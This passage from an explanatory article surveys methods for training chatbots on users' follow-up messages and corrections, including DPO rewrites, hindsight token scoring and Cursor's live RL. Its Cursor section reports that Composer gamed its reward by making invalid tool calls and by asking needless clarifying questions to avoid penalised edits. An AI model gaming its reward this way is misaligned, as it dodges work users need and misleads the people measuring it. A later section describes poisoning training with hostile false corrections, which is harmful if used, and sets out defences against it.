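The researchers gave each follow-up to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model they were training, and had it rewrite the previous reply. They paired each rewrite with the original reply for DPO. They also summarised each user's past messages into a short description of their preferences, called a persona, and included it in the training.

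The original replies came from ChatGPT, and the researchers did not want to train Llama on those. They kept the users' messages and had Llama write new replies to fit them. A user's complaint could therefore be about an error that the new reply doesn't contain.

The table compares this method with two others. In one, Llama wrote new replies without seeing the old reply or the follow-up. In the other, a reward model chose between Llama's replies with no information about the user. The WildChat column shows how often OpenAI's o3 model preferred the trained model's reply to ChatGPT's original. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult technical requests.

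| Training | WildChat | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New replies without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model alone | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |

Llama gained 13.8 points on WildChat from training on new replies, and the users' follow-ups added another 5.7. On the two standard benchmarks, the follow-ups added about one point or less, and the reward model did far better without them. The follow-ups seem to have helped most with requests like those in the conversations they came from.

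Even that benefit depended on heavy filtering. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, as well as pairs that looked low in quality for other reasons. The gains were about 20 points with the filters and about three without them. Liu and colleagues, who argue that user feedback is too noisy to train on reliably, did not filter this way, which may be one reason their results were worse.

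The filters could also remove good corrections. If a reward model can't distinguish the right catalogue number for an obscure asteroid from a wrong one, the corrected reply could score lower because of a small difference in wording, and the pair would be removed. Another filter dropped every pair whose rejected reply had a length below 1,878. The paper does not give the unit, but whether it is characters or tokens, the filter would drop a correction to a one-line answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital.

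Jin and colleagues also trained Llama on 10,000 simulated conversations about mathematics. The simulated users said where the first mistake was, in messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but never how to fix it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The researchers did not compare this with rewrites made without these hints, so it is unclear how much of the rise the hints explain.

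### Scoring the old reply in hindsight

A model can often identify what was wrong with a reply once it has read the user's response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the model with access to that response to train the model without it. The method needs no new reply, reward model or classifier.

They first add the follow-up to the original request, with a note that it is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. They then run the model over the old reply, which consists of tokens (words or parts of words), and record how likely each token is with the follow-up and without it. For a request *x*, a follow-up *o* and the *i*th token *yᵢ*, the score is

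*Aᵢ* = log [ π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before that token. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely when the model sees only the request.

For example, suppose the model gives the number 11195 a probability of 40% without the follow-up "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" and 5% with it. If the number is a single token, its score is log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.1. If the word "asteroid" is equally likely either way, its score is zero. Training therefore makes the wrong number less likely and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.

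A preference pair is less precise. If GPT-4o writes a new 300-word description of Perdix, it will differ from the old one in hundreds of ways, and DPO promotes all of them along with the right number. But the hindsight method scores only what the model wrote, so it pushes 11195 down and directly boosts 8758 only if the model sometimes writes it during training.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 of the WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding requests. The other two models, both versions of Olmo 3, improved only slightly on most tests.

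There is less evidence that the training corrected factual errors. Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge and reasoning, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs, did not change. The gains on the other benchmarks could come mostly from better style and from following instructions more closely.

To check whether the gains came from copying the logged replies, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those replies. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying can't explain the gains. A harder test would be to train with follow-ups from unrelated conversations. If the scores still rose, the users' messages would not be the cause.

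The researchers also argue mathematically that, under idealised assumptions, the method trains a model to do what users value. One assumption is that the model treats the follow-up as evidence about which reply came before it. This assumption fits complaints badly, because a user is most likely to write "not 11195" after a reply that contains 11195. A model that reasoned this way would therefore make the wrong number more likely. In practice, the researchers prompt the model to use the message as guidance, which is probably why the scores usually point in the right direction.

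### One wrong number and four responses

Suppose a chatbot gives the number of the asteroid Perdix as 11195 in a long reply, and four users each respond in a different way. Nobody has run this comparison, but the researchers' published instructions suggest what each method would probably do.

| User's response | WildFeedback | Jin and colleagues' rewrites | Hindsight scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "that is incorrect, it is 8758" | Favours a new reply with 8758 | Favours a rewrite with 8758, if it passes the filters | Makes 11195 less likely |
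| "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" | The same, if GPT-4o recognises a complaint | Possibly nothing, if GPT-4o sees a new question | Makes 11195 less likely, perhaps by a smaller amount |
| "thats wrong" | Favours a new reply, which may also be wrong | Favours a rewrite, which may also be wrong | Makes whatever the model now doubts less likely |
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The softened correction, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?", contains more information than the flat "That is incorrect" because it names both numbers, but GPT-4o is more likely to miss it. In WildFeedback, GPT-4o reads the whole conversation, so it can see that 11195 came from the chatbot. The instructions that Jin and colleagues published show GPT-4o only two of the user's messages and leave out the reply between them. GPT-4o would see a request to describe Perdix followed by the softened correction, and would have to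 guess where 11195 came from. It could easily mistake the correction for a new question. It is less likely to misread "That is incorrect", which is clearly a response to something.

The hindsight method avoids this problem because nobody has to classify the message first. But the model still has to interpret the question as a correction, and the paper does not compare softened and direct versions of the same message.

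A separate experiment suggests that misreading polite complaints could be common. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from users' reactions while in use, after a larger model labels them. The larger model labelled about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks as approval. It had also written those reactions, so real ones might be easier or harder to interpret. The system's latest version learns only from reactions that the larger model classes as clear verdicts. That should prevent some mistakes, but the system will also learn less from polite users.

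When a user writes "thats wrong", all three methods depend on the information the model already has. If GPT-4o lacks the number of Perdix, it may make up another number, and the new reply will still count as the better one in the pair. In hindsight scoring, the model may assign a lower probability to a correct statement elsewhere in the reply.

Users who leave without replying provide no training signal for these methods. Jin and colleagues use a second method for requests without a follow-up. Llama writes 64 replies, and a reward model ranks them using the user's persona. This method uses the request, but it doesn't show that 11195 was wrong.

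Training on a user's next message may do slight harm if the user ignores the error and changes the subject. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated follow-ups, such as a multiplication question after a request for an email, produced scores close to zero. The scores were occasionally slightly positive, especially for tokens the model had been unsure about. If the model half-guessed a catalogue number and got it wrong, a change of subject could therefore make the wrong number a little more likely next time.

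### Cursor's live training

Cursor makes a code editor with its own coding model, Composer, and trains that model on developers' reactions to it. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Daily Dose of DS, a machine-learning course site, dates it to March 2026. "RL" is reinforcement learning, in which a model does more of whatever earns a reward.

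Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens from the model's interactions with users, and converts the users' responses into rewards. It uses these rewards to adjust the model, runs a set of coding tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor works this quickly so that the feedback it trains on comes from the current model or one very close to it. The reward is noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

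In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and replies came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't explain how they identify a dissatisfied message, so the count may miss mildly worded complaints. The figure for edits also reflects code that users deleted without complaining, but neither measure would reveal a bug that nobody noticed.

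Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One used tool calls, the fixed-format instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so failures in those examples never counted against Composer, and it learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad results.

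The other method was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some questions are useful, as the hymn user's quick answer to GPT-3.5 showed, but Composer had a reason to ask even when the request was clear. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling sharply and changed the reward.

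Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users need their work done. They say that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Both of Composer's tricks worked because its reward did not capture that. Cursor could fix them because they left visible signs in the data, whereas code that looks right but fails months later would leave none. Cursor also still uses simulation, and *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits that later model's improvement partly to more complex simulated environments.

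### False and hostile corrections

A model can be trained on a false correction, such as a user's denial that 9791 is prime, and a hostile user could submit one deliberately. If the chatbot correctly answers 8758 and a user replies, "that is incorrect, it is 11195", GPT-4o and Llama could both write new replies with the wrong number, and hindsight scoring could make the chatbot less likely to answer 8758.

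To guard against harmful requests, Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o that its replies should be safe, and Jin and colleagues told Llama to follow safety and ethical guidelines whatever the user suggested. Neither instruction would stop a wrong catalogue number, because that kind of error isn't a safety problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that malicious feedback could still get through. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself tell well-meant feedback from hostile, and that a user could gradually steer a model that kept adapting to them.

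One false correction among 50,000 exchanges would probably have little effect on what a model says about a well-known fact, because many other conversations would contradict it. But few people ask about Perdix, so a single message might be the only feedback. A hostile user would therefore have the most influence over obscure facts, which other users are also least likely to check.

#### Filtering

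Developers can filter out suspicious corrections before training, but rules about wording are a poor way to do this because someone who wants to deceive a chatbot has no reason to hedge. A system that learns only from corrections that clearly say the answer is wrong would accept the false "that is incorrect, it is 11195" and might reject the honest "isn't it 8758 not 11195?"

Filters that judge content are better, but the reward model that Jin and colleagues used may not know an obscure fact.

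#### Agreement across users

Another defence is to require several users to agree, as Amazon did before Alexa adopted a new rule. A developer can also limit the effect of exaggerated feedback by using the median, or middle value, instead of the average. Suppose four users' ratings imply that they value short answers at 2, 3, 3 and 4 on some scale, and a fifth user exaggerates and reports 100. The average is 22.4, but the median is 3.

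*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a training method that represents each user's preferences as a list of numbers and takes the median across users for each number. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, users can't get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

That protects against one dishonest user, but not against someone with enough accounts to move the median. It also concerns preferences, where the majority view is a reasonable target. The majority can be wrong about facts, and many people believe, for example, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If only one user has ever asked a question, there is nobody to compare them with.

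Training on feedback from many users can help even when none of them is hostile. Jin and colleagues trained one model on feedback from 1,268 people and another on the same amount of feedback from ten heavy users of the chatbot. The first model did better on their WildChat test.

#### Independent checks

A developer can also combine feedback with evidence that users don't control. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta did this with the "love" reactions that people can give to its Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. Meta trained one reward model to predict these reactions, a second on the judgements of expert annotators, and a third to detect harmful replies, then used all three together. A false reply that users loved could still get a low score from the second model, if its training data had taught it to recognise the error.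 The result also depends on how much weight each score gets, as OpenAI found with its thumbs-up ratings.

Looking up the claim is a more direct check. Doing this for every message in a log would be a lot of work, but a developer only needs to do it for corrections that would change a factual answer. A user who just writes "Thats wrong" can't teach the model a particular false fact, but checking that correction means checking the whole reply.

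### Do simulated users correct like real ones?

Researchers often test these methods on simulated users, because recruiting people is slow. To see whether a model could adapt to one person, Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual, simple answers and commented on each reply. The trained model's replies suited this user better than the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and in more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon adapted.

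The simulated user was unusually helpful. It had instructions to comment only on whether the reply matched its preferences, and the judge had instructions to ignore factual accuracy. Real users often say nothing, and in See and Manning's study of an Alexa chatbot, they expressed dissatisfaction after only 15% of the errors. If a real user commented on 15% of replies, it would take about 330 replies to collect the 50 comments that the simulator gave in 50 replies.

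*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the largest comparison of simulated users with real people, compares 31 simulators with 451 people who completed 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback, while the real users made finer distinctions between aspects of quality. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

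Simulation can also change which mistakes an agent appears to make. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents left out required information or included wrong information in 31.4% of cases with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% with real people, depending on the group. Other errors were more common with some groups of real people than with simulated users. When an agent chose the right action, it got the details wrong in 32.2% of cases with simulated users, but in 45.8% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer relying on the simulator would underestimate how often the agent made this kind of error with these speakers.

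*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) concludes from such findings that the differences make simulators less useful for testing and training, and tries to train more realistic ones. Cursor says it uses live reactions partly because a person is much harder to simulate than the computer they are using. However, *UserRL* (2025) reports that models trained with simulated users also did better with real people in some evaluations.

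These studies compare ratings, task success and types of failure, but none directly measures whether simulated users correct errors as real ones do. Researchers could test this with recorded conversations in which a chatbot made a known error. They would show a simulator each conversation up to and including the error, have it reply or end the conversation, and compare its response with the real user's. They should compare how often each noticed the error, how often they mentioned it, how bluntly they did so and whether they gave the right answer. A simulator that corrected every error in full would make a training method look better than it would be with real users.
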